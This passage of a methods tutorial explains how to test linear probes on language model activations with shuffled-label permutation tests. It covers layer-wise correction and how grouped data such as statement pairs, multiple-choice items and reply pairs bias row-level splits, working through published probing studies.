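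The added 1 counts the real labelling among the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions and proofs behind the formula. The formula is exact when all shuffles give different labellings and none repeats the original. Researchers normally draw each shuffle independently, so repeats can occur, and the exact p-value is then slightly smaller than the formula's. Phipson and Smyth give an example with two groups of five, which have only 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the real score, the exact p-value is 0.0080, compared with 0.0099 from the formula. For 42 derails among 100 prompts, there are about 2.8 × 10²⁸ arrangements, so the difference is negligible.

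Phipson and Smyth also point out that the p-value is still valid when m is small, though a real effect is harder to detect.

### Twenty layers, twenty tests

Jalal-Kamali ran one permutation test per layer. If the 20 tests were independent and no layer carried any signal, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. But with 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, which the correction raises to 20 × 1/201, or 0.0995. No layer can then reach 0.05, however good the probe.

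| Shuffles per layer | Lowest possible p | Most layers for which a corrected p can reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 10 |
| 399 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 50 |

A better remedy is to include the choice of layer in the test. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies each shuffle to all layers and keeps only the highest score, measured relative to a baseline. Comparing the highest real score with these maxima gives one p-value for the whole network, which needs no further correction. The maxima are higher than typical shuffled scores. If 20 layers had independent scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would average 59%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but the effect still appears in practice. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026),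 shuffled labels give a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers and up to 0.622 at the best one.

Jalal-Kamali's main finding would very probably pass such a test. Even if the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the peak of 0.866 would be more than four standard deviations above chance, and ten other layers scored nearly as high. The weaker results at layers 4 to 12 are less likely to pass.

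Comparisons between layers also require the same folds throughout. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) samples the rows and assigns the folds once, then reuses them at every layer and for the shuffled-label control, so differences between layers cannot come from one layer getting an easier split. The paper also runs the control at every layer, so each real score has its own baseline.

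Twenty layers, 200 shuffles and five folds require 20,000 probes, each with its own search for a penalty. *Excess Separability* reduces this computation by using a probe whose held-out predictions equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix depends only on the activations and the folds, so the researcher computes it once per layer and fold assignment, and each shuffle then needs a single multiplication. According to *Excess Separability*, the permutation stage for 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles takes seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression does not allow this shortcut, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels.

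### A smaller model reads the same prompts

A low p-value shows that the activations are related to the labels, but not why. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model might represent that ambiguity. To measure this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses. This probe predicted the larger model's derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.72.

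For the 70B model, 0.72 is therefore a more demanding reference than 0.5. Its best layers score about 14 points above 0.72, but Jalal-Kamali gives no significance test for that margin and acknowledges that part of it may come from the larger model processing the prompt in more detail.

Interventions give stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. Jalal-Kamali subtracted the average activation of the other prompts from that of the derails at layer 40, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model responded to 50 test prompts. The derail rate rose from 40% without intervention to 86% at the strongest positive setting, and fell to 0% at the strongest negative one. Removing the direction at every layer reduced derails from 21 to 9 of 50. With the two halves of the data swapped, derails fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and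 23 derails, respectively. The random direction serves as a baseline for the intervention, as shuffled labels do for the probe, by showing what the same operation achieves without information about the classes.

### Which labels to shuffle, and which steps to rerun

Researchers use "shuffled labels" to mean several different procedures. The one that takes the least computation is to train the probe once on the real labels, then shuffle only the test labels and score the same predictions again. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this from repeating the whole procedure, including training, after each shuffle. Keeping the classifier fixed tests whether that particular classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does, and captures the variation that comes from training.

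Others shuffle only the training labels, retrain, and score the probe on the real test labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that distinguishes ten emotions scored 63.6% with real labels and 10.6% after this shuffle, against an analytic chance of 10%. When classes are equally common, the mean accuracy is still 1/K because the shuffle favours no class for any test row, but the spread can be much larger.

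Suppose the activations form two tight clusters, one per class, with 50 training rows each, and a strong penalty prevents the probe from distinguishing rows within a cluster. Shuffling the training labels might give one cluster 27 labels of class A and 23 of class B, and the other the reverse. The probe then assigns the first cluster to A and the second to B, so it scores either 100% or 0% on the real test labels, depending on which cluster received more A labels. Shuffled runs average 50%, but because roughly four in ten match the 100% scored by the probe trained on the real labels, the p-value is near 0.4.

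If the researcher also shuffles the test labels, each cluster in the test set contains a mix of both classes, and the scores stay near 50%. This is the better choice for a permutation test. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) permutes the labels separately within the training and test data, which also preserves the class balance in each.

Every step that uses labels has to be repeated after the shuffle. Suppose a researcher selects the 100 dimensions that best separate the classes in the full dataset, then cross-validates a probe on them. The selection has used the test labels, so the real score is too high. If the researcher keeps those dimensions and shuffles the labels afterwards, the shuffled score is still at chance, because the dimensions were chosen for the real labels and have no connection to the shuffled ones. The comparison therefore does not expose the error. If the researcher repeats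 the selection with each set of shuffled labels, the shuffled scores also rise above chance, which shows that the procedure is faulty. Jalal-Kamali's rerun includes the choice of penalty for the same reason.

### Two null hypotheses

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two ways to build a null distribution for testing a classifier. The first is the label shuffle above, whose null hypothesis is that the data and the labels are independent. The second keeps the labels in place and, within each class, shuffles the values of each feature dimension separately among the rows. Each dimension keeps its distribution in each class, but the dimensions no longer vary together within a class. The null hypothesis is that the dimensions are independent given the class.

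Suppose the first dimension is a signal, +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The second dimension is the same noise without the signal. A linear probe can subtract the second from the first and classify every row correctly. Shuffling within classes destroys the match between the two noise values, so the second dimension becomes useless and the best possible accuracy falls to 63%, the same as using the first dimension alone. Shuffling the labels lowers accuracy to 50%.

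If a probe beats shuffled labels but not shuffled features, the activations still carry information about the property, but the probe gains nothing from relationships between dimensions beyond those the class itself creates. Jalal-Kamali ran only the shuffled-label test, which is the relevant one for a claim that activations predict a derail.

### Three kinds of evidence in retrieved documents

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) reports shuffled-label scores for a three-class probe. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents related to a question and passes them to a language model along with the question. The probe had to predict whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, insufficient, or contradictory.

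The experiment used 2,391 questions, each paired with three sets of five documents. The first set had one document with the answer, the second had none, and the third had two documents with different answers. Invented names replaced the real ones in the answers so that models could not rely on memory. The resulting 7,173 rows were split equally among three classes, so chance accuracy was 1/3. A logistic regression on activations at the last token of the prompt reached accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 across 16 models.

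With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 0.332 over the 13 models that Huq and colleagues list, with a standard deviation of 0.013. Means for individual models ranged from 0.326 to 0.341. The binomial standard error for 1,435 test rows is 0.012, close to the reported spread, as theory predicts for a single test set that shares no rows with the training set. The standard deviations for individual models range from 0.005 to 0.024, which suggests that each is based on only a few shuffles, though Huq and colleagues do not state how many. Even the lowest accuracy with real labels is more than 25 standard deviations above the shuffled mean, so more shuffles would not change the conclusion.

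But the shuffled-label baseline does not show which property of the documents the probe detects. Huq and colleagues created each contradictory document by replacing the answer in the original one, so only the contradictory sets are built to contain two almost identical documents. A probe that detected only this duplication would also fall to 1/3 under shuffled labels.

The result also cannot confirm that the split was sound, because shuffling all the labels independently of the question would give 1/3 whether the split was by question or by row. Huq and colleagues describe a split by question, which should keep each question's three rows together and make the number of test rows a multiple of three. The test set has 1,435 rows, which is not a multiple of three but is 20% of 7,173, rounded up. Some rows may have dropped out for another reason, but a row-level split would also produce this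 number.

### When the shuffled mean is not at chance

A small deviation from 0.5 is usually noise. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a control with random labels on 1,000 activations gave average balanced accuracies of 0.486, 0.485 and 0.478 for three vision-language models. All three are below 0.5, but they come from one random seed, and averaging over layers does not remove the chance error from using a single labelling. The binomial standard error is 1.6 points, so even the lowest score is consistent with chance. For m independent shuffles, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the shuffled scores divided by √m. With Jalal-Kamali's 200 shuffles and a standard deviation of 8 points, it would be 0.6 points, and a shuffled mean of 0.53 would need an explanation.

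When the shuffled-label mean is above chance, the assumed chance value is often wrong. Plain accuracy on the 42/58 class split could average anything up to 0.58 even if the procedure is sound. If the chance value is right, a mean clearly above it indicates that information about the test labels has reached the probe. A researcher may have used the test rows when selecting features or penalties, or duplicates may have kept the same label through the shuffle and ended up in both the training and test sets. The excess over chance is a rough measure of how much the procedure gains without any real signal.

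Mean accuracy falls below chance when the training labels are negatively correlated with the test labels. For example, if 100 rows are split evenly between two classes and one row is held out at a time, the training set always has 49 rows from the held-out row's class and 50 from the other. A probe penalized so strongly that it always predicts the more common training class then scores 0%, with real or shuffled labels.

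## True and false statements about cities: probes that score below chance

A probe that has learned nothing should score near chance, so a score far below chance needs an explanation. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) reports such scores on tasks where chance was 50%. The discussion under the post traced them to the random split. In a small balanced dataset, if the training set has more true statements than false ones, the test set has more false statements than true ones.

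### A network with scrambled weights

Marks wanted to know whether language models represent combinations of features that seem useless to them. Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations, putting "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input then has three yes-or-no properties, which are whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. The exclusive or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds.

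The activations came from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the full stop that ends every statement, and had 5,120 dimensions. Marks trained logistic regressions on 80% of each dataset (2,400 rows) and tested them on the other 20% (600 rows). The probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although there is no obvious reason for the model to compute this XOR.

As a control, Marks shuffled the entries of every weight matrix along its last dimension. This erases what the network learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word always enters the scrambled network as the same vector. They did no better than 75% on the XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two words is present. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one word is present, since that rule is right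 for three of the four combinations. The probes could not detect truth at all, and some accuracies were far below 50%.

### How the commenters found the cause

One commenter asked how a probe trained with any reasonable loss function could score below 50% on a two-class task. The commenter argued that if the labels are pure noise, the probe should learn to predict the more common class every time.

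Marks replied that the probe had probably overfitted to individual words. If most of the training statements that mention India happen to be true, the probe learns to call statements about India true. Because "India" has no correlation with truth in the full dataset, it must then correlate with falsehood in the test set. Marks conceded that the training and test sets came from the same distribution but were not independent, and added, "I see people do this all the time". A commenter then restated the argument using an example of ten statements about India, exactly five of them true.

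The original objection fails for two reasons. First, with 5,120 dimensions and 2,400 training rows, a logistic regression can fit noise and need not always predict the more common class. Second, a probe that did would score slightly below 50% on average. If 3,000 statements are half true and half false, and a researcher picks 600 at random for testing, the more common class in training is the less common one in the test set, so the probe would average about 48.5%.

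### Ten statements about India

The effect is much larger within small groups. Suppose eight of the ten statements about India go into the training set and two into the test set, and the probe gives every statement about India the label that was more common in training.

| Two test statements | Eight training statements | What the probe learns | Correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 3 true, 5 false | India means false | 0 of 2 | 2/9 |
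| one true, one false | 4 true, 4 false | nothing | 1 of 2 | 5/9 |
| both false | 5 true, 3 false | India means true | 0 of 2 | 2/9 |

The expected accuracy is 5/9 × 50%, or 27.8%, and no split gives more than 50%. Other countries do not cancel this out, because each balanced country also lowers the expected score. The effect weakens as groups grow. With 100 balanced statements about India and the same 80/20 split, the expected accuracy would be about 42%.

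Reversing such a probe's predictions would not make it useful. A probe with 28% accuracy on this test set would score 72% when reversed, but only because the two parts of this dataset have to add up to five true and five false statements. On new statements about India, both versions would score 50%.

### The direction of the bias

The same reasoning covers groups of any composition. Take a group of m rows with labels +1 and −1, and call the sum of the labels S. Squaring S gives the sum of all m² products of two labels. In m of these products a row is paired with itself, and each of those equals 1. The other m(m − 1) products pair two different rows, so their average is

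(S² − m) / (m(m − 1))

Suppose a random split divides a group of m statements, each labeled +1 or −1, between the training and test sets. If the group's labels sum to S, the average product of a training label and a test label is r = (S² − m)/(m(m − 1)), and the two labels match with probability (1 + r)/2. When labels are drawn by coin toss, S² averages m, so r averages zero and the split causes no bias. In a balanced group, S is 0 and r is −1/(m − 1). When all labels in the group are the same, S² is m² and r is 1.

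The table applies this to groups of ten, assuming that true and false statements are equally common in the dataset as a whole.

| True and false in the group | Chance that a training label matches a test label | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 44.4% | down |
| 6 and 4 | 46.7% | down |
| 7 and 3 | 53.3% | up |
| 10 and 0 | 100% | up |

A row-level split lowers scores when the labels within groups are more evenly mixed than random draws would make them, and raises scores when they are more alike. For example, splitting the candidates for a four-option question between the training and test sets lowers the score, because exactly one candidate is always correct. Splitting answers that depend on the same medical fact raises the score, because they tend to share a label.

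The probe's accuracy can differ from the match probability. A probe that cannot recognise the group neither gains nor loses accuracy, while one that pools several training rows can amplify a weak relationship. In the India example, a single training statement's label matches a test statement's label 44.4% of the time, but a majority vote over eight training statements is right only 27.8% of the time.

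If the researcher keeps each group on one side of the split, the probe trains on no labels from the test groups, so it cannot learn anything helpful or misleading from their composition.

### A statement and its negation

Marks's data can be grouped by negation as well as by country, since every statement has a negation with the same city, country and prefix. If Marks split the original and negated datasets independently, about 80% of the test statements had their counterpart in the training set. If Marks split both datasets the same way, the pairs stayed together and only looser groups, such as countries, were divided between the training and test sets.

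A divided pair can bias different probes in different directions, depending on the property:

| Property | "Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada." | "Bob: The city of Calgary is not in Canada." | Effect of dividing the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | true | false | down |
| "Alice" XOR "not" | false | true | down |
| "not" XOR truth | true | true | up |

For truth, the pair is a balanced group of two, which is the most extreme case because r is −1. A probe that has memorized the label for "Calgary, Canada" in training but cannot combine those words with "not" will give the test statement its counterpart's label and be wrong every time. This could easily have produced the very low accuracies in the scrambled network, which had lost the computation that handles negation.

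The last property in the table, an XOR, is equivalent to whether the city is in the named country, which is the same for a statement and its negation. A probe could score well on it by memorizing city-country pairs. Marks reported good accuracy for this XOR in the trained model, but with independent splits some of it might come from memorization.

The split cannot explain the main finding, the trained model's nearly perfect accuracy on "Alice" XOR "not", because dividing pairs lowers that score. But the same bias may also have lowered the scrambled network's score, so its failure to beat 75% is weaker evidence that random weights cannot produce the XOR. Fabien Roger, another commenter, called experiments with accuracies far below 50% "sketchy" and ran a simulation instead. He passed artificial vectors through ten randomly initialised layers and found that a linear probe could not recover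 XORs unless the input contained many copies of each feature. He noted that such redundancy is common in language models, though perhaps not to the extent needed.

### Would more data have helped?

Marks then repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated inputs. Each consisted of random text from LLaMA-13B, then either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, then "true" or "false", and then "banana" or "shed". Marks tested whether probes could detect which option each input contained at each of the three positions, in both LLaMA-2-13B and a scrambled copy. Marks described this mainly as a sanity check that accuracies far below 50% do not occur with a larger dataset.

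The rerun changed the structure of the data as well as its size. The cities data contain groups of statements about the same country, balanced between true and false, and the generated texts have no comparable groups. An absence of very low scores could therefore come from the new structure rather than the additional rows. By the formula above, the bias depends on the size and composition of each group, not on the total number of rows. A dataset of 100,000 statements and their negations would still consist of balanced pairs, and a random split would still separate many of them.

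The probes also still had enough dimensions to overfit. If Marks again trained on 80% of the data, there were 5,120 dimensions for 8,000 training rows. That ratio, 0.64, is above the threshold of 1/2 at which Candès and Sur found that random balanced labels become separable. Overfitting alone gives scores near 50%, so the much lower scores also require a negative relationship between training and test labels.

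### Sampling with replacement

The commenter abhatt349 instead proposed drawing both the training set and the test set at random from the full dataset, with replacement, so that each draw is independent of the others. The commenter suggested drawing 500 training rows and 100 test rows from each of the two datasets.

If training and test statements are drawn independently with replacement, a probe that can detect only that a statement mentions India scores exactly at chance on average. Suppose there are ten such statements, five true and five false. A test draw has a 1/10 chance of being the same statement as a given training draw, in which case the labels match. If the statements differ, their labels match with probability 4/9. The total probability of a match is 1/10 + 9/10 × 4/9, or 50%.

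But a probe with thousands of dimensions can memorise individual statements. In 500 draws from 1,500 statements, each statement has a 28% chance of appearing at least once, so about 28% of the test rows would be exact copies of training rows. A probe that memorised its training set and was right half the time on the other rows would score 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5, or 64%. With 1,200 draws, the number of rows Marks took from each dataset for training, 55% of the test rows would be copies and the same probe would score 78%.

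abhatt349 acknowledged the leakage and considered it "pretty fine" at the smaller sizes. The expectation that no probe would then score significantly below 50% is reasonable. The trouble is that a score of 60% would no longer indicate any signal, because a useless probe could reach it by memorising. Marks's original question was whether a network represents a feature at all, and for that purpose an upward bias is worse than a downward one.

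Two other remedies avoid the copies. The researcher can keep every statement together with its negation and, for the countries, hold out whole countries at a time. Alternatively, the researcher can stratify the split by country and label, so that the eight training statements about India are always four true and four false, and the word "India" doesn't predict the label in training. Stratifying doesn't help if a statement is separated from its negation, because a single statement has only one label and can't be balanced on its own, so the pairs have to stay together in either case.

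### Older cases in machine learning and neuroscience

Ron Kohavi described the extreme version in 1995, using a classifier that always predicts the most common class in its training set. He applied it to a well-known dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, so its accuracy should be about 33%. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one flower at a time, it scores 0%, for the same reason as the heavily penalized probe on 100 evenly split rows. The training set always has one fewer flower from the held-out species than from each of the others, so the classifier never predicts the correct species. Every fold gives the same result, which makes the estimate look perfectly stable.

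Neuroscientists got below-chance scores when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings to tell two experimental conditions apart. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) showed in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* that when there are few examples and the effect is weak, cross-validated accuracies have a lopsided distribution and can fall considerably below chance. They traced this to the averages of the measurements, which have to balance out between training and test data just as label counts do.

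Suppose there are five equal folds with the same number of examples from each condition, and D is the difference between the two conditions' averages in the full sample. The training folds hold four fifths of the data, so

0.8 × D_train + 0.2 × D_test = D

If D is zero, D_train and D_test must have opposite signs unless both are zero. If a classifier learns from the training data that condition A gives higher readings, condition A will give lower readings in the test data. This happens in every fold, so averaging over folds does not remove it. When D is positive, the two differences have the same sign as long as D_test lies between 0 and 5D, so a large enough effect overcomes the problem.

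This is consistent with the earlier result that shuffled labels average 50%. Across many shuffles, D is sometimes close to zero and sometimes large by accident, so scores below and above chance balance out. A single low score can occur after a sound split because the sample averages happened to be close. In Marks's data, however, the balance is part of the design, so a new random split would show the same bias.

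Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values and null distributions from permutation tests. A blog commentary, also titled *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016), agrees and accepts that accuracy alone is not enough, but calls some of the paper's null distributions "very oddly-shaped".

An ordinary permutation test would not have revealed the cause of the low score in the cities case. Shuffling labels freely over all the statements destroys the balance of true and false labels within countries and pairs, so the shuffled scores would centre on 50% while the real score stayed far below. A shuffle can reproduce the low score only if it preserves the number of true and false labels in each group.

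Jamalabadi and colleagues also studied the upward bias, in data where each condition consists of several subclasses. According to an announcement by BCCN Munich, a computational neuroscience centre, a classifier can use these groupings to score above chance even if both conditions come from the same distribution. The bias grows with the variance between subclasses and depends on how many there are. To correct for it, they permuted the labels of whole subclasses, which kept the false positive rate at the intended level.

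### When a low score is real

Some below-chance results have causes other than the train-test split. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* reports classifiers that identified familiar items from brain activity in one dataset but scored significantly below chance on others, starting about half a second after the item appeared. The training and test data came from different experiments, so a high average in one did not force a low average in the other. The reversal occurred when classifiers were trained on faces or objects that participants had learned in the laboratory, but not on famous faces or familiar music. The paper interprets it as a sign of real cognitive processing, possibly related to control processes, but the cause of such reversals is still unknown.

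Probes of language models can reverse in the same way. On statements without "not", truth always has the same value as whether the city matches the country (the XOR of "not" and truth), so a probe trained only on those statements cannot distinguish the two. On negated statements the two always have opposite values, so a probe that had learned whether the city matches the country would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but that probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Holding out whole groups would remove a low score caused by splitting a pair or country between training and test data, but it would not remove this reversal, because the probe has learned a different property.

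## Four-option questions: splitting and shuffling by item

Splitting the candidate answers to a four-option question between the training and test sets lowers a probe's score, just as splitting a statement and its negation does. Shuffled labels reveal this fault only if each question still has exactly one answer labeled correct after the shuffle.

### Ranking answers to science questions

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, probed four language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They recorded one activation per candidate, as in the running example, but their main labels came from the probability the model gave each option, averaged over different orders of the options. They trained a linear probe to score the more probable answer in a pair above the less probable one.

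The test set was all 1,165 four-option questions in the ARC-Challenge test split, none of which appeared in training. Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points for that many questions.

The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the correct answer scored highest. The baseline ranks candidate answers by average log probability per token, without a probe.

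| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on small preference gaps | Probe trained on large gaps | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 55.5 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 59.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 42.8 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 48.4 | 86.6 | 83.3 |

Every probe scores far above 25%, but two of the Gemma probes fall below the baseline, which is a more demanding reference. The probes in the last column were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, so they never received a correctness label, yet they pick the correct answer on 70% to 83% of new questions. A high score on a sound split may therefore come from a probe that detects which answer the model prefers.

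Yu and colleagues also trained probes on real correctness labels, using either pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer or pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. For all four models, on ARC-Challenge and two other datasets, probes trained on the first kind of pair beat the log-probability baseline and probes trained on the second kind fell below it. Both were tested on the same questions, so the split cannot explain the difference.

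*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier and widely copied design. It trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and several false reference answers. The paper describes a random 4:1 split into training and validation sets but does not specify whether the split is by question or by answer. The released code samples question numbers, so all answers to a question stay in the same set. A researcher working from the paper alone could easily split individual answers instead, which would bias the results in a direction that is hard to predict. A probe that memorised questions would lose accuracy because each question has both true and false answers, while a probe that memorised wording could gain accuracy because the true answers to a question are often close paraphrases of each other.

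### When a row-level split divides a question

Suppose the activations in the running example contain no information about correctness, and the probe can detect only which question a row belongs to. After a row-level split into five folds, the best score this probe can give a held-out candidate is the share of correct candidates among those for the same question in the training set.

If the held-out candidate is correct, its siblings are all wrong, so its score is 0. If it is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the correct sibling is in one of the four training folds, which makes the score at least 1/3. In the other 20% of cases, the correct sibling is also in the test fold, and the score is 0.

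The correct candidate therefore loses 80% of its comparisons with wrong ones and ties 20%, so

AUROC ≈ 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.1

A few candidates (0.8%) have no siblings in training, which changes the result by less than 0.01. A probe that lowers its score further with every wrong sibling in training does even worse, at about 0.04, because a held-out correct candidate can have three wrong siblings in training, while a wrong candidate whose correct sibling is also held out has at most two.

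The choice of metric determines whether anyone would notice:

| Metric | Row-level split | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 within the question | 0.2% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 75% for always predicting "wrong" |

Plain accuracy barely changes because the probe almost never predicts "correct". The share of correct siblings exceeds one half only when the correct candidate is the only sibling in training. But top-1 accuracy collapses, because the correct candidate has the lowest score of the four unless all four are in the same test fold. This occurs for one question in 125, and the correct candidate is then picked from the four-way tie a quarter of the time.

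Item-grouped cross-validation returns this probe to exactly chance performance. All four candidates for a test question now get the same score. That score appears once among the correct candidates and three times among the wrong ones, so the two sets of scores have identical distributions. A random correct candidate scores above a random wrong one as often as below, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 in every fold. All four candidates tie on every question, so top-1 accuracy is 25%.

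A real probe usually picks up some signal as well, so the leak only lowers its score. A researcher who gets an AUROC of 0.7 has no reason to suspect the split, even if grouped folds would have given 0.8.

### Two published reversals and a split by pairs

The same calculation for items with two candidates, one of each label, gives an accuracy of 10%. Under an 80/20 split, 80% of the test rows have their sibling in training. A probe that memorised the item gets all of those wrong and guesses on the remaining 20%.

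*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a result fairly close to this figure. It uses a dataset called NQ-Swap, in which each example has one version where the supplied text conflicts with the expected answer and one where it does not. A probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 24.4% with a row-level split and 56% with a split by example.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports a leak in both directions and a false conclusion drawn from it. The data are pairs of chatbot replies to the same request, one of which a person preferred. The first version of the paper tested two linear probes. One scored each reply separately and was 21.75% accurate. The other used the difference between the two replies' activations and was 84.5% accurate. That version concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison between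 replies, not as a property of each.

Both scores came from splits that put rows from the same pair in both the training and test sets. The two replies in a pair have nearly the same text but opposite labels, so the first probe fell below chance. Mirrored rows raised the second probe's score. Reversing a pair flips both the label and the sign of the difference d, and a linear rule without an intercept satisfies w·(−d) = −w·d. A probe that classifies a training row correctly therefore also classifies its mirror image in the test set correctly.

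With the split made by pair, the first probe labels 54.9% of replies correctly and the second picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs. When Kirin used the first probe to rank the same pairs, it scored 60.8%, and the difference from 61.5% was indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for a comparative representation had disappeared. The comparison was never a good test of it in any case, since w·(h₁ − h₂) is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. (The corrected run also kept the end of long conversations instead of the beginning, so the split does not account for every point of the change.)

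Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their matched pairs of prompts together. The two prompts in a pair share a question but have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised questions would have scored about 10% under a row-level split, whereas leakage usually inflates accuracy. Dividing the pairs could therefore have hidden a signal, but memorising questions could not have produced their 99.2% accuracy. Dividing them might have helped a probe that memorised the wording of the choices, if similar choices recurred across prompts, but keeping pairs together does not prevent that either.

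Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that their shuffled-label control rules out artifacts because its accuracy stayed near 50% at all 36 layers. As with the retrieved documents, that conclusion is too strong, because a probe that relied on vocabulary typical of long-term choices would also drop to 50% with shuffled labels. Their better evidence is that the probe trained on prompts without explicit time words scored above 95% at its best layer on a second dataset that does use them.

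### Three ways to shuffle the labels

After a row-level split of the running example, a label shuffle can expose the leak or miss it completely, depending on which unit the researcher shuffles.

A shuffle across all rows spreads the 500 positive labels at random over the 2,000 candidates. About 42% of the questions end up with exactly one correct candidate, 32% with none, and 26% with two or more. As with the statements about cities, this destroys the balance within each group, so the AUROC averages 0.5 even though the split still divides questions between the training and test sets.

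A shuffle within each item moves the positive label to a random candidate of the same question. Each question still has exactly one positive label, so the calculation above applies. The shuffled AUROC is 0.1, which exposes the leak even when the real score is high, because shuffling removes the signal and leaves the leak.

The third option is to reassign whole lists of four labels among the questions. If question 17 (answer C) receives the list from question 240 (answer A), then A becomes the correct candidate for question 17. This also preserves one correct candidate per question and gives 0.1 after a row-level split.

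In the opposite kind of dataset, all rows of an item share one label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 texts, each twice, and a coin toss decides each text's label. After a row-level split into five folds, 80% of the test rows have their copy in training. A probe that memorises its training rows gets all of these right and half of the others, so its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, on random labels. Shuffling labels across all rows removes the link between the two copies' labels and returns accuracy to about 50%. Reassigning labels by whole item gives both copies the same new label, so accuracy stays at 90%.

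The table summarises both datasets. For the four-option questions the scores are AUROCs, and for the copied texts they are accuracies.

| Labels | Four options, row-level split | Four options, grouped folds | Copies, row-level split | Copies, grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no signal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled across all rows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled within each item | 0.1 | 0.5 | no change to labels | no change to labels |
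| Whole-item labels reassigned | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Shuffling only the training labels, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, is no better at detecting a leak than shuffling across all rows, because it also removes the relationship between a test row's label and the labels of training rows from the same item.

The unit of shuffling also matters when the split is sound, because it determines how widely the shuffled scores vary. Suppose 100 documents have activations recorded at 20 tokens each, and every row carries its document's label. If a useless probe gives all tokens of a document the same prediction, its score depends on 100 outcomes and has a standard deviation of 5 points. Shuffling across all 2,000 rows makes the labels independent, so the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. A useless probe that scored 58% would then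 appear to be 7 standard deviations above the 50% chance level instead of 1.6.

### What each shuffle keeps in the baseline

Within-item and whole-item shuffles give different baselines when the correct answer is more often in one position than another, as it is in many datasets. If the answer is A on 40% of the questions and the activations reveal the position, a probe can score 40% by always picking A. A within-item shuffle spreads the correct answers evenly over the positions, so the baseline is 25% and the probe's 40% looks meaningful. A whole-item shuffle keeps 40% of the answers at A, so the baseline is also 40%. Whole-item shuffling requires every question to have the same number of options, or separate shuffles for each group of questions that do.

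Kirin gives an extreme example of a position effect. A small nonlinear network was trained on pairs of replies in random order but tested with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun of that protocol, it scored 94.9%. Reversing the order lowered the score to 19.2%, because the network picked the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. Averaging the network's outputs over the two orders gave 64.7%. A whole-item shuffle would leave the labels in such a test set unchanged, since every pair has the same list of labels. Scoring every pair in both orders is the better remedy.

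Unequal numbers of options create a different problem. SafetyBench, another dataset that Yu and colleagues used, has questions with two, three or four options. Suppose for simplicity that half the questions have two options and half have four. A probe that detects only the number of options can give higher scores to all candidates in two-option questions, because half of them are correct, compared with a quarter in four-option questions. Its AUROC is 0.625 even with grouped folds, although it can't tell correct candidates from wrong ones within a question. Shuffling across all rows gives a baseline of 0.5, so the probe appears to detect correctness. Shuffling within each question gives the right baseline of 0.625.

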